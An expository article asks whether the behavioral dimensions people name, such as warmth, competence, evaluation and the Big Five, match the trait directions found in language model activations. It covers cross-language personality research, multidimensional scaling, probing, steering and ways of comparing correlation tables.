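# Whether the behavioral dimensions people name match the dimensions models learn

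## What is compared, and what would count as a match

People describe how others behave with words such as warm, honest, pushy and competent. In 1936, the psychologists Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert listed about 18,000 such terms. Psychologists have since used ratings and statistics to reduce this vocabulary to a few broad dimensions, including warmth and competence. More recently, researchers have found that the internal states of large language models also vary along dimensions that track traits, roles and emotions. Whether the two sets of dimensions match depends partly on the evidence and partly on what should count as a match.

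Suppose a user complains that a chatbot is "warm but dishonest". A named dimension is a contrast that people put into words and use to describe behavior, and this complaint uses two, warm versus cold and honest versus dishonest. The user also assumes that an agent can be high on one and low on the other. An engineer who wants to act on the complaint looks for warmth and honesty in the numbers the model computes. She may well find one quantity that rises with warm replies and another that rises with honest ones. She still won't know whether the two quantities are related in the same way as the user's two words, or whether raising honesty would leave warmth unchanged.

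### From judgements to a few dimensions

The human side usually starts from a table of ratings. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) uses a very large one, in which volunteers on a public website rated fictional characters from 1 to 100 between two opposite descriptions, such as cowardly and brave. After averaging over raters, each scale has a profile of 2,000 numbers, one per character. Two scales are close if the characters who score high on one tend to score high on the other. The Pearson correlation measures this closeness. It is 1 when two profiles rise and fall together, 0 when they have no linear relation, and −1 when one rises exactly as the other falls. The correlations for all pairs of scales form a square table, the correlation matrix, with a row and a column for every scale.

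A table of several hundred traits is too large to take in, so analysts condense it. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the scales that captures the most variation, then the uncorrelated sum that captures the most of what remains, and so on. If two scales correlate at 0.8, the first component captures 90 percent of their joint variation, so one number can replace both with little loss of information. Factor analysis starts from the same correlations but treats them as the effect of a few unobserved variables. Fischer and Karl (2019), in *A Primer to (Cross-Cultural) Multi-Group Invariance Testing Possibilities in R*, call component analysis a descriptive reduction and factor analysis a measurement model, and add that the results are often similar in practice. Both methods produce loadings, which measure how strongly each scale is linked to each factor or component.

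A trait's loadings depend partly on the analyst's choices. When there is more than one factor, infinitely many positions of the axes account for the same variation equally well, and analysts rotate the axes to a position they find easy to interpret. Loadings also depend on how the data are laid out. The semantic differential, in which people rate things between opposite adjectives, usually yields evaluation, potency and activity. Its data form a three-way block of raters, things and scales, which the analyst has to flatten before correlating anything. Mayerberg and Bean treated every pairing of a thing with a scale as a separate variable and got two types of factor, some consisting of scales within a single thing and others of scales across things.

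People can also skip the adjective scales and judge only how alike two trait words are. Their answers make a table of dissimilarities, which multidimensional scaling turns into a map where similar words lie close together. *Generating semantic maps through multidimensional scaling* (van der Klis and Tellings, 2022) gives the example of a table of driving distances between cities, from which the method recovers roughly where the cities lie. In the classic version, the analyst squares the dissimilarities, shifts the table so that its rows and columns add up to zero, breaks it down into its main axes of variation and keeps the largest few as coordinates. A quantity called stress measures how far distances on the map depart from the original judgements. Adding dimensions lowers stress, and researchers commonly stop adding them once the improvement becomes small. So the researcher decides how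 many dimensions to keep and what to call the axes. The judgements determine how far apart words such as "kind" and "cruel" lie, but not which directions the axes point in.

### Directions inside a model

A language model splits text into small pieces called tokens and passes each through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers called the activation. In Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, the small open model that Geng and colleagues studied, the list has 3,584 numbers, so each activation is a point in a space of 3,584 dimensions. A direction is a line through that space along which some property increases. As *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) explains, the place where a perpendicular from the activation meets the line reflects how strongly the property is present.

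The simplest recipe for a direction is subtraction. Collect texts that show a trait and texts that show its opposite, average the activations within each group, and take the difference:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the average activation for the texts with the trait, and μ⁻ is the average for the others. If warm replies average (3, 1, 2) at some layer and cold replies average (1, 1, 5), the warm direction is (2, 0, −3). *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) computes a direction for altruism this way. The researchers took pairs of altruistic and non-altruistic answers and had a second model score each answer from 0 to 100. They kept the pairs in which the altruistic answer scored at least 50 and the non-altruistic answer scored below 50, then averaged the differences in activation.

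Cosine similarity measures how far two directions a and b point the same way:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Dividing by the denominator removes the effect of their lengths. The result is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions, so a table of cosines between trait directions can be compared with a table of correlations between trait ratings. In *PERSONA* (2026), a study of personality control in models, the directions for opposing traits had strongly negative cosines, as the meanings of the trait words would suggest.

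### Reading a property and changing it

A probe is a simple classifier or regression that reads a property off activations. A direction θ can be used as a probe with little extra work. The probe multiplies a new activation by θ entry by entry, adds up the results, and labels the text warm if the total exceeds a threshold. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports that a direction averaged from fifty labelled examples came within 2.1 percentage points of logistic regression, a standard trained classifier, fitted to fifty examples. Because a probe has so many dimensions to draw on, it needs a baseline. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, Li and Kim (2026) also fitted every probe on shuffled labels, and counted a success only where the real probe did significantly better, by at least five percentage points.

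The engineer can't tell from good accuracy alone which direction she has found. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of models under conflicting instructions, researchers computed directions in three standard ways. All three separated the two classes cleanly, yet the average absolute cosines between the directions were only 0.02, 0.07 and 0.30. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes one way this can happen, which also applies to the engineer's case. Suppose honesty and warmth overlap in the model, and her labelled texts vary in warmth whether or not they are honest. Logistic regression will tilt its honesty direction to reduce interference from warmth, but a difference of means will not. It is then unclear which direction should be called "honesty". Marks and Tegmark, who worked with true and false statements, found the methods about equally accurate,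 but the difference-of-means directions had more causal influence on the model's output.

To establish that, they had to intervene. Steering means adding a multiple of a direction v to the activation h at some layer and letting the model carry on from there:

h ← h + αv

The number α sets the strength of steering, and a negative α pushes toward the opposite pole. In *PERSONA*'s tests, trait scores rose with α, but unevenly. The model was already so dependable that this score had little room to rise, and it strongly resisted steering toward self-interest. The reason to steer, according to the survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), is that a property can be readable from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use it. Personality seems to be an example. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites work by Frising and Balcells on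 the Big Five, the five broad factors of a standard personality model, in which directions were effective as probes but weaker for steering.

### Comparing two tables

A profile over 2,000 characters and a list of 3,584 activation values can't be compared directly because they have no units in common, but both sides can use the same list of traits. Each side then yields a square table with those traits as its rows and columns. The Mantel statistic is the correlation between the entries of the two tables, with each pair of traits counted once.

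Suppose that in people's ratings warm and honest correlate at 0.7, honest and skilled at 0.5, and warm and skilled at 0.1, while the model's cosines for the same pairs are 0.8, 0.6 and 0. The Mantel statistic, which is the correlation between these two sets of numbers, is 0.996. Halving every cosine would leave it unchanged, because a correlation depends on the pattern of the entries, not their overall level.

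Ordinary significance tests do not work here because the entries are not independent. Moving one trait changes its relation to every other trait. The analyst instead shuffles the trait labels of one table thousands of times, keeping rows and columns in the same order, and counts how often the shuffled table matches the other table as well as the real one does. Three traits have only six possible orders, so the 0.996 above is very weak evidence of a match. Geng and colleagues had 385 traits, which make 73,920 pairs.

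### Three grades of match

People's dimensions and the model's match in their relations if the same traits go together and the same traits oppose each other in both. A high Mantel statistic is evidence of this. They match in their main axes if the same few dimensions account for most of the variation in both. They match under intervention if a change along the model's direction alters the behavior people name without altering other behaviors.

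Relations can match while axes do not. Draw three traits as arrows of length 1 on a flat map, then turn all three counterclockwise by 45 degrees:

| Trait | Before the turn | After the turn |
|---|---|---|
| warm | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| honest | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.14, 0.99) |
| skilled | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |

The turn leaves the cosines unchanged at 0.8 for warm and honest, 0.6 for honest and skilled, and 0 for warm and skilled, so the Mantel statistic between the two maps is exactly 1. But every trait has moved relative to the axes. Before the turn, the horizontal axis is warmth and the vertical axis is skill. Afterwards, the vertical axis runs close to honesty, and the horizontal axis has warm on one side and skilled on the other.

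Nobody should read meaning into arbitrary coordinates, but component analysis finds its own axes. The turn carries those axes along with the traits, so the analysis would return the same components for both maps as long as the arrows keep their lengths. Measured from the origin, the main component of these three arrows lies exactly along honest and accounts for two thirds of the variation. Skilled could be twice as long if skilled and unskilled replies differ more in their activations than warm and cold ones do. Every cosine would stay the same, because cosines don't depend on length, but the main component would move to within ten degrees of skilled. Components are also unstable when two of them account for nearly equal variation. If the variation is exactly equal, any rotation of the pair fits equally well, and a little noise decides which axes the analysis returns.

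Psychologists face the same difficulty when they compare factors from two countries. Fischer and Karl recommend first using Procrustes rotation, which rotates one group's loadings to match the other's as closely as possible. Tucker's phi, essentially the cosine between two columns of loadings, then measures the agreement. By convention, values above 0.85 count as fair similarity and values above 0.95 as equivalence. In Fischer and Karl's example, with data from New Zealand and Brazil, phi was 0.97 and 0.98 for the two factors, while a stricter coefficient gave 0.81 and 0.89. A claim that two sets of axes match is hard to assess without knowing how much rotation the analyst allowed and which coefficient they used.

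The engineer's complaint is about intervention. On the map before the turn, pushing one unit along warm also moves the activation 0.8 units along honest, and not at all along skilled. Her honesty probe would register an off-target effect, a change in a property other than the one she is steering. She might try to raise honesty alone by pushing only along the part of honest that lies at right angles to warm, but on this map that part points exactly along skilled. A real activation space has thousands of dimensions, so the remaining part need not line up with another trait, but she can only find out by steering whether it still governs honesty in the chatbot's replies. Comparing tables cannot replace that test, since a model could hold the whole human pattern of relations in its activations and use none of it when it writes. Geng and colleagues accept this limit and call their comparison "structural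 and not causal". A direction might also steer honesty without off-target effects in a model whose main axes look nothing like warmth and competence.

### Who judges, and whose behavior

Studies in this area use the same trait words when measuring four different things: people's judgements of people, people's judgements of machines, a model's representations of characters, and a model's own behavior. Research on warmth and competence began with people judging people, and the raters in Geng and colleagues' data were judging fictional people. The user with the complaint is judging a machine and may not mean quite the same thing by these words. Calling a friend dishonest implies that the friend deceives on purpose, but a user may call a chatbot dishonest because it made up a reference.

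A model can represent a trait without having it. It needs some representation of cruelty to continue a villain's lines, so a cruelty direction that researchers extract from such text does not by itself show how the chatbot treats its users. When Geng and colleagues prompted a model with a trait alone, 18 of 54 morally loaded scales had too few usable replies at the harmful end. None did when they told the model it was a particular character known for the trait, so their main directions come from a model playing characters. Beckmann and Butlin distinguish shallow roles from personas, which they define as stable profiles of dispositions. They cite findings that a helpful assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, while a model in which researchers have induced the character more deeply does not.

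A direction may also represent the user. Beckmann and Butlin measured where Qwen 3 32B fell along the direction that separates its usual assistant manner from other roles, during a conversation that drew it toward claiming to be conscious. Holding the model near the assistant end during its own turns barely changed the readings during the user's turns. They suggest, on what they call preliminary evidence, that the model uses the same direction to represent the user. If warmth works the same way, averaging a warmth reading over a whole conversation partly measures how warm the user was.

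## Ratings on adjective scales across languages

In the 1950s, the psychologist Charles Osgood developed the semantic differential to measure what words mean to people. He described the method with George Suci and Percy Tannenbaum in *The Measurement of Meaning* (1957). A rater gets a page with a concept such as "mother" at the top and a column of scales below it, such as good–bad, strong–weak and fast–slow. Each scale has seven positions. The middle one is neutral, and the three on either side mean slightly, quite and extremely. Positions on the good–bad scale are scored from +3 at the "good" end to −3 at the "bad" end.

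Factor analysis then condenses the scales, so that sweet–sour and clean–dirty, for example, can share a factor. *The Affect of Symbols* (James, 2015) reports that three factors accounted for 60 to 65 percent of the variability when Americans rated concepts on a large, random selection of scales. Osgood called them evaluation (good or bad), potency (powerful or powerless) and activity (lively or quiet). The three factors are uncorrelated over a broad mix of concepts so, as *Cultural variations in sentiments* (Heise, 2014) explains, you can't tell from a thing's power whether people think it is good.

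Once the factors are known, four scales per dimension are enough, and averaging them gives each concept a profile of three numbers. Male students in Indiana rated "father" 2.46 for evaluation, 2.54 for potency and 0.76 for activity, and "daughter" 1.47, −0.04 and 1.11. They thought well of both but saw only the father as powerful. These profiles leave out much of a concept's meaning. In Heise's data from Brazil, "storekeeper" (1.2, 0.5, 0.4) and "most people" (1.0, 0.4, 0.6) have nearly the same profile, though the ideas are clearly different. James calls the small number of dimensions a "fatality" for measuring meaning in general, but a strength for measuring feelings about words, because dimensions this broad apply to nearly anything.

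### Osgood's comparison of 21 communities

The three dimensions might have been specific to American English. Osgood, May and Miron reported a test of this in *Cross-Cultural Universals of Affective Meaning* (1975), and Heise describes the procedure. Translating American scales would have assumed that other languages share the same dimensions, so people in each community supplied their own. They said which adjectives they associated with 100 familiar concepts, such as mother, danger and thunder. They then gave an opposite for each adjective, and the pairs became 50 local scales. In each community, 200 teenage boys rated the 100 concepts on those scales, and the researchers averaged their ratings.

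The joint analysis avoided most of the translation problem. It combined 50 scales from each of 21 communities, 1,050 in all, and each scale had an average rating for each of 100 concepts. The researchers could therefore correlate scales from different languages without deciding whether the adjectives meant the same thing. Only the concepts needed equivalents in every language. The main factors in the combined table were again evaluation, potency and activity, and every community had scales for all three. Nine more communities joined later, bringing the total to 30.

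The scales behind each dimension varied more than this result suggests. James lists the short forms that came out of the project, with four scales per dimension. Three of them look like this in rough English translation:

| | American English | Delhi Hindi | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | good–bad, nice–awful, sweet–sour, helpful–unhelpful | good–bad, glad–angry, superior–inferior, nectarlike–poisonous | good–bad, pleasant–unpleasant, happy–sad, comfortable–uncomfortable |
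| Potency | strong–weak, big–small, powerful–powerless, deep–shallow | brave–cowardly, heavy–light, difficult–easy, fast–slow | brave–cowardly, heavy–light, difficult–easy, big–small |
| Activity | fast–slow, alive–dead, noisy–quiet, young–old | thin–thick, hard–soft, serious–fickle, strong–imperfect | active–inactive, noisy–quiet, hard–soft, plain–colorful |

The evaluation scales are easy to recognize in every column, but the Hindi activity scales are not. Fast–slow measures activity in American English but potency in the Hindi ratings from Delhi.

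Communities can also share a dimension and disagree about where concepts fall on it. In a second stage of the project, 40 boys per community rated 620 concepts on the local short form. The project's data were later lost, but Heise had bought a printout for 17 of the communities in 1978. He correlated the average ratings for each pair of communities. For evaluation, the correlations ran from 0.38 to 0.90, and all but one were above 0.5. For potency, they ran from 0.24 to 0.82. For activity, they ran from −0.18 to 0.80, and three pairs in ten fell below 0.20. Heise found clusters of communities that agreed more with each other on activity than with communities in other clusters.

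He also measured the distance between two communities' profiles for the same concept. The typical distance was a little over one point, about the step from "slightly good" to "quite good". When he shuffled the ratings among concepts within each community, the distances grew, so the communities do share many of their feelings about particular things. But some distances were much larger, such as the 5.0 points between Germans and Malaysians on wine.

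### What adjective scales can miss

An analysis can't reveal a dimension that the scales leave out. Osgood's group took the adjectives for its scales from local people, who supplied them in response to words such as "thunder" and "mother". Those words gave them little reason to come up with "honest" or "pushy". The semantic differential is therefore better evidence about how people feel about things in general than about how they describe conduct.

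James replaced the adjectives with 64 pairs of abstract drawings. Students in Urbana, Delhi, Helsinki, Münster and Tokyo rated 50 concepts by marking a position between the two drawings in a pair. In the American data, the best pair for evaluation had a loading of 0.94, while the best pairs for the other two factors had loadings of 0.74 and 0.60. Several pairs worked for evaluation across cultures, but for potency and activity James could recommend only drawings chosen separately for each culture. Evaluation also carried over best between cultures with the Hindi and Japanese adjectives.

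A scale's meaning can also change with the thing rated. For example, "strong" is praise for a rope but a complaint about a smell. Darnell reviewed ten years of semantic differential research in a 1964 thesis and argued that, for particular kinds of things, evaluation had not proved independent of other judgements. In James's American data, for instance, strong–weak, officially a potency scale, loaded 0.69 on evaluation and only 0.14 on the factor meant for potency. A defender can fairly answer that the three dimensions were only ever claimed to be independent across a very broad mix of concepts, but then anyone who studies a single kind of thing, such as people or chatbots, cannot assume that they are.

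Teenage boys were a convenient sample for comparing communities because age and sex stayed the same everywhere, but they can't represent women or adults. The factors varied even among American college freshmen. Wozniak divided a sample of them into three groups by how open or closed their belief systems were, and had them rate 19 concepts on 40 scales. The middle group produced evaluation, activity and potency, plus a factor he called tautness. The most open and most closed groups produced evaluation and dynamism, along with predictability and "sensory-ennui". Some of this variation is probably noise, because factors from small groups are unstable, but evaluation appeared in all three groups.

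### Starting from the words for people

*Lexical Studies of Indigenous Personality Factors* (Saucier and Goldberg, 2001) sets out the main premise of the lexical approach, which is that speakers coin and keep words for the differences between people that they care about. If a language has many words for a quality, the quality is probably important to its speakers. The words describe surface behavior and need not reveal its causes. Researchers collect the person words from a dictionary, drop the rare ones, and have people rate how well each remaining word fits themselves or someone they know. Factor analysis then groups words that tend to apply to the same people.

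In English, Warren Norman's team went back to a newer edition of the dictionary that Allport and Odbert had used. They extracted 18,125 terms and cut them to roughly 2,800 names of stable traits. Lewis Goldberg reduced these to 1,710 and later worked with a set of 540. Students' ratings on these words produced the Big Five:

- extraversion, which includes sociability, assertiveness and confidence
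- agreeableness, which includes warmth, generosity, gentleness and humility
- conscientiousness, which includes order, industry and dependability
- emotional stability, the opposite of anxiety and irritability
- intellect, which includes imagination and which some questionnaires replace with openness to experience.

German words gave much the same five factors as English words, but words in other languages often did not. Saucier and Goldberg compared studies in English and 12 other languages, and found that agreeableness split into two large factors in Italian and Hungarian studies, while Hebrew and Philippine studies supported seven factors. The fifth English factor had no common core across languages and could contain intellect, imagination or unconventionality, depending on the study. *Cross-Culturally Recurrent Personality Factors* (2005) describes a comparison of six European studies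 in which conscientiousness held up, extraversion and agreeableness often split, and emotional stability and intellect often did not form coherent factors.

Agreement improves when the analyst extracts fewer factors. With three, Saucier and Goldberg found broad versions of extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness, at least when people rated others rather than themselves. With two, the words divided into dynamism, which covers liveliness and boldness, and social propriety, which covers good conduct. With one, favorable words separated from unfavorable ones. This single factor is Osgood's evaluation, and "dynamism" is his name for potency and activity combined. People apparently distinguish strength from liveliness when they judge a mix of things such as thunder, mothers and battles, but tend to merge the two when they judge each other.

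### Nine languages and two dimensions

Most of the languages in that comparison were European. Saucier, Thalmayer and colleagues (2014), in *A Basic Bivariate Structure of Personality Attributes Evident Across Nine Languages*, gave the two-factor result a harder test. They used existing ratings in Chinese, Korean, Filipino, Turkish, Greek, Polish and Hungarian, and added new ones in Maa, the language of the Maasai, and Supyire Senoufo, a language of Mali. They left out English because they needed it to compare the others. The data sets contained between 217 (Senoufo) and 901 (Greek) descriptions of people, and between 190 (Maa) and 561 (Hungarian) words.

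Most of the Maasai and Senoufo participants could not read, so an interviewer read out the 200 or so most common words for describing people. Each participant described someone they thought highly of, and nearly all then described someone they thought less of. The researchers analyzed the two sets of descriptions separately, so that no participant counted twice, and averaged the results.

In each of the nine languages, the researchers extracted two factors and took the 50 words most strongly tied to each, which gave 900 native terms in total. Translators had rendered these terms with 680 different English words before anyone planned this analysis. The main test used the 20 English words that recurred in at least five of the languages. If the two factors were the same everywhere, a word like "honest" should fall on the same factor in Chinese as in Maa.

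Seventeen of the twenty words fell on the same factor in every language where they were used. Ten belonged to a factor named social self-regulation: honest, kind, generous, gentle, good, obedient, respectful, diligent, responsible and, at the negative end, selfish. Seven belonged to dynamism: active, brave, bold and lively, with timid, weak and shy at the negative end. The other three, happy, quiet and bashful, usually fell on dynamism but not always. Each word was placed once per language, and 112 of the 117 placements fitted this pattern. If a coin toss had decided each placement, a word used in five languages would have stayed on one factor one time in sixteen, and about one of the twenty words would have been consistent. The researchers had some freedom in choosing which factors to match across languages, but far too little to explain seventeen consistent words.

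The consistency is real, but a test built on words that recur across languages is bound to favor what the languages share. In the African languages Senoufo and Maa, the strongest markers of dynamism look closer to good and bad fortune than to a lively temperament. In Senoufo, the low end was embarrassed, disappointment, suffering, cold and fatigue, and the high end was well-being, luck, very clean, peace and happiness. In Maa, the low end was depressed, lame, illness, poverty and bewitchment, and the high end was wealthiness, well-known, healthy, courageous and brave. Social self-regulation had more familiar content in both languages, with honesty and goodness opposite quarreling and trickery in Senoufo, and truthfulness and respect opposite deception and gossip in Maa.

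Saucier and colleagues reported weaker agreement beyond two factors. At three to seven factors, the two African languages did not agree strongly with each other or with the languages studied before. With a single factor, all nine languages again showed a contrast between favorable and unfavorable terms, with an emphasis on morals.

The two factors, social self-regulation and dynamism, don't correspond exactly to warmth and competence, because competence words are split between them. "Diligent" and "responsible" fall under social self-regulation with "honest" and "kind", while "clever" and "intelligent", which were among the markers in at least three languages, fall under dynamism with "bold" and "lively". A stable competence dimension based on ordinary trait words would therefore have to combine words from both factors found across these nine languages. Still, in a separate study of American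 adults, the two factors overlapped considerably with warmth and competence, and also with Big Five scales. Dynamism correlated at 0.79 with one measure of extraversion, and social self-regulation correlated at 0.69 with the matching measure of agreeableness.

### Two factors or three

De Raad, Barelds and colleagues (2010), in *Only three factors of personality description are fully replicable across languages*, set the limit one factor higher. They extracted solutions with one to six factors from each of 14 sets of trait ratings, which covered 12 languages. For each of the 91 pairs of sets, they compared the two structures after Procrustes rotation, using only the trait words that both sets shared. They concluded from the average match that solutions with three factors replicate but solutions with more do not. Michael Ashton and Kibeom Lee disputed this conclusion, and the group defended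 it in a reply, *Only three personality factors are fully replicable across languages* (2010).

Saucier and colleagues interpret the same comparison less favorably, finding that no solution reached a truly acceptable match and none did better than the two-factor one. The disagreement is partly about how high the coefficient must be to count as a match, since it has no natural threshold. The comparison is also limited because words without a counterpart in the other language drop out. Three factors may well be common to most of the languages in De Raad's set, but the Maa and Senoufo results are a reason not to extend that to all languages.

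Vocabulary can be used to test whether a dimension is universal without any raters, because a dimension can hardly be universal if many languages lack words for it. In *Human Attribute Concepts*, Saucier, Thalmayer and Bel-Bahar (2014) searched dictionaries of 12 languages with little or no contact with one another, including Hopi, Fijian, Inuktitut and Afar, and extracted 16,857 terms that could describe a person. Only 28 English concepts had an equivalent in all 12 languages, and another 41 had one in 11. Words for morality and competence were about as widespread as words for basic emotions. The key words of personality models with one or two dimensions were markedly more widespread than those of models with five or six. As the paper points out, people may still grasp an idea that their language has no word for, but the missing word suggests they have had less occasion to mention it.

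### Big Five questionnaires in poorer populations

Researchers who think the Big Five are universal mostly use translated questionnaires instead. The questionnaires were written for the five factors, and the researchers check whether the answers group as intended. The five-factor model does very well on this test in most places. In one project covering 50 countries, only India, Morocco, Botswana and Nigeria had an average match with the American structure below 0.90, though college students supplied the data. Robert McCrae and Paul Costa, who built one of the main questionnaires, object to dictionary studies because a language may lack adjectives for some real differences between people. They may be right about personality, but gaps in a language's vocabulary are still evidence about which dimensions its speakers name.

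*How Universal Is the Big Five?* (Gurven, von Rueden and colleagues, 2013) was the first test of the Big Five in a largely illiterate indigenous society, the Tsimane of lowland Bolivia, who farm, hunt and fish. A Tsimane interviewer read a translated 43-item questionnaire aloud to 632 adults from 28 villages, who averaged 1.2 years of schooling. After Procrustes rotation toward an American sample, the average match was 0.62. Leaving out reverse-phrased items, such as "is reserved" on an extraversion scale, raised it to 0.76. Correcting for a tendency to agree with everything did not improve the match overall, and Tsimane with some schooling matched the American structure no better than those with none. When 430 people rated their spouses, the match fell to 0.56.

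Two factors did stand out among the Tsimane. Gurven and colleagues call them prosociality, which combines sociability with trust and forgiveness, and industriousness, which combines thoroughness, perseverance and energy. They differ from the two factors found in the nine languages, where "lively" and "kind" belong to different factors and "diligent" goes with "kind". The items came from an American questionnaire, so the difference could come from the items as much as from the people. For instance, "reserved" went together with "talkative", probably because the Tsimane took "reserved" to mean not boastful. *How Universal Is the General Factor of Personality?* reports that a single general factor is easier to find among them.

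Laajaj, Macours and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges to capture the big five personality traits in non-WEIRD populations*, analyzed face-to-face answers to Big Five questions from 94,751 people in 23 low- and middle-income countries. The average match with an American sample was 0.73. When the analysis used 15 items that most of the surveys shared, only two of 23 data sets had every item on the right factor. But the average match was 0.90 among volunteers from 14 of the same countries who filled in the questionnaire on a website. The researchers therefore doubt that culture is the main cause of the weaker match in the face-to-face surveys, and point to poor schooling, habits of agreeing or disagreeing regardless of the question, and the presence of an interviewer.

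The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive. The website's visitors were young and highly educated and had to answer in English, Spanish, German or Dutch, so they may have more in common with American students than with their neighbors. However, the gap was about as wide in Colombia and Kenya, where the survey and the website shared a language. *Personality and Personality Disorders in Urban and Rural Africa* describes a trial in Burkina Faso that also found an unstable structure of normal personality across regions and languages, and attributes the instability to the difficulty of translation.

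The best counterexample comes from Mongolia. *The Big Five and Big Two personality factors in Mongolia* (Minkov, Sokolov and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of a nationally representative sample of 1,500 adults. The researchers wrote the questions with Mongolian social scientists and avoided negative wording. The five factors came out reasonably well, and no more clearly among people who were educated, urban, better-off or answering online. A further analysis of the five factors grouped extraversion with openness, and conscientiousness with agreeableness and emotional stability. However, the researchers kept only the three items that worked best for each factor and tested the result on the same respondents. The study shows that Mongolians can make the five distinctions when asked in suitable words, but it leaves open whether Mongolian trait words would fall into five groups by themselves.

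### How much detail holds, and how far raters agree

The contrast between favorable and unfavorable is stable across all these methods and populations. A second dimension, with energy and boldness at one end, is common, but its content varies from place to place. The languages De Raad studied support a third. Five factors describe educated people's questionnaire answers and English and German trait words well, but not human judgement in general. A language model whose traits did not fall into the Big Five could still match most of the world's languages as well as English does.

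In a review of lexical studies in 16 languages, Saucier found that structures with one or two factors replicate most easily, but that those with more factors probably predict better. The two-factor structure is crude. It groups "kind" and "honest" together under social self-regulation, so it doesn't separate the two qualities that someone distinguishes by calling a chatbot "warm but dishonest." People everywhere can presumably tell kindness from honesty, but they don't share a standard set of broad axes that separates the two.

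Agreement within a culture is a different matter from agreement between cultures, and high correlations between countries say little about it. Heise's figures compare averages of 40 boys. If two typical raters correlate at r, the averages of two groups of n raters from the same population correlate at

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r at only 0.2 and n at 40, this comes to 0.91. Differences within a country can also be as large as differences between countries. On Heise's overall measure of distance, White Americans were 33.6 from Black Americans and 32.8 from Germans.

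In the Tsimane study, the interviewer rated each person after about 45 minutes together. His ratings of shyness correlated at −0.58 with the person's own extraversion score, but his ratings of talkativeness correlated with it at only 0.18. His shyness ratings also correlated at about −0.5 with agreeableness and openness, so he and the people he rated seem to have agreed more on a general impression than on separate traits. When 34 people answered the questionnaire again about a year later, their two sets of scores correlated at 0.43 on average, compared with about 0.65 for Western adults. This low consistency limits how well their scores can agree with anyone else's ratings.

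This limits what a comparison with a language model can show, because such comparisons usually use average human ratings. Under the formula's assumptions, with r at 0.2, a model that perfectly reproduced the average ratings of a very large group would correlate at only about 0.45 with any one person in it.

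## Judgements of similarity between trait words

People who rate a friend on an adjective scale such as warm–cold use that dimension whether or not they would have thought of it themselves. Multidimensional scaling avoids this because people only indicate which words belong together, and the analyst names the axes afterwards. But the researcher still picks the words, so the list can leave out a dimension, just as a set of scales can.

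### Sorting traits into people

The best-known map of this kind comes from *A Multidimensional Approach to the Structure of Personality Impressions* (1968), by the psychologists Seymour Rosenberg, Carnot Nelson and P. S. Vivekananthan. Participants sorted trait words into piles, each representing a real person they knew. They could make any number of piles but could put each word in only one, and they put words that suited nobody in a miscellaneous pile. The researchers inferred how similar words were from which ones participants assigned to the same person, rather than asking participants to judge similarity directly.

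Friendly and Glucksberg (1970), in *On the Description of Subcultural Lexicons*, repeated the procedure at Princeton with 40 of the same words and 20 items of campus slang. For each pair of words i and j, they counted the students who put the two in different piles. This count, d, is misleading by itself. A student who knows two kind people may give "warm" to one and "helpful" to the other, and the words then look unrelated. Rosenberg's measure of dissimilarity therefore compares the company that two words keep:

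S_ij = Σ_k (d_ik − d_jk)²

The sum includes every word k on the list. Suppose 6 of 15 students separate "warm" from "sincere", 7 separate "helpful" from "sincere", and 14 separate "irritable" from "sincere". Then "sincere" adds 1 to the dissimilarity of "warm" and "helpful", and 64 to that of "warm" and "irritable".

Two dimensions were enough to map the similarity judgements for Rosenberg's words and those of the Princeton freshmen. On the freshmen's map, warm, sociable, happy and popular lay opposite unsociable, boring, unpopular and humorless. In another direction, industrious, scientific, persistent and serious lay opposite irresponsible, foolish and unreliable. To check whether these directions were social and intellectual, Friendly and Glucksberg asked other freshmen how good or bad a person with each trait would be in social activities, or in intellectual and academic ones. They then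 used regression to find the line across the map that best fit each set of ratings. The fit was close, with correlations of 0.92 for the social axis and 0.89 for the intellectual one.

The axes met at 65 degrees in Rosenberg's map and at 56 degrees in the freshmen's, rather than at right angles. Raters thought that being "intelligent" helped in social life as well as in academic work, but that being "sociable" made little difference to academic work. Moving toward intellectual merit on the map therefore also means moving some way toward social merit.

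Susan Fiske, Amy Cuddy and Peter Glick later made warmth and competence the standard names for two dimensions much like these. In their account, people first want to know whether a stranger means well, and then whether the stranger can act on those intentions. The new names shift the emphasis slightly, since a popular or funny person doesn't necessarily mean well. Honesty is harder to place. On the freshmen's map, "honest" lay between "helpful" and "intelligent", but "dishonest" lay among "irresponsible", "unintelligent" and "foolish", far from "cold". On this map, "warm but dishonest" would be a fairly ordinary description of a chatbot. However, the two broad factors that Saucier and colleagues found in nine languages put "kind" and "honest" together. A map based on 15 freshmen can't settle where honesty belongs, but the difference shows that the answer can depend on the method.

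Mapping the Princeton seniors' judgements required a third dimension, because the seniors had learned distinctions that the freshmen had not. In campus slang, a "wonk" was an unattractive introvert who studied all the time, and a "lunch" was a graceless student with no social appeal. Freshmen knew that both words were insults and placed them close together. Seniors placed "wonk" well toward the good end of the intellectual axis, apart from "lunch". Trait maps evidently reflect some local knowledge, which people acquire by hearing others use the words.

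Friendly and Glucksberg called the third dimension "Princeton social desirability", and seniors' ratings on that quality fitted it well. But its axis lay only 12 degrees from general social desirability, so it explained little that the general axis did not. They suggested that introversion–extraversion might describe the seniors' map as well. The sortings were evidence that two dimensions were too few, but they did not establish what the third one was.

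### Shared axes with personal weights

A group map is an average, and it can conceal two kinds of disagreement. People may use different dimensions, or they may use the same ones and care about them to different degrees. In 1970, J. Douglas Carroll and Jih-Jie Chang published a method for telling these apart, INDSCAL, short for individual differences scaling. It assumes that everyone shares one map but that each person stretches or shrinks it along each axis. For a map with two axes, a person's distance between words i and j is

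d_ij = √[w₁(x_i1 − x_j1)² + w₂(x_i2 − x_j2)²]

The x values are the words' positions on the shared map, and w₁ and w₂ are that person's weights.

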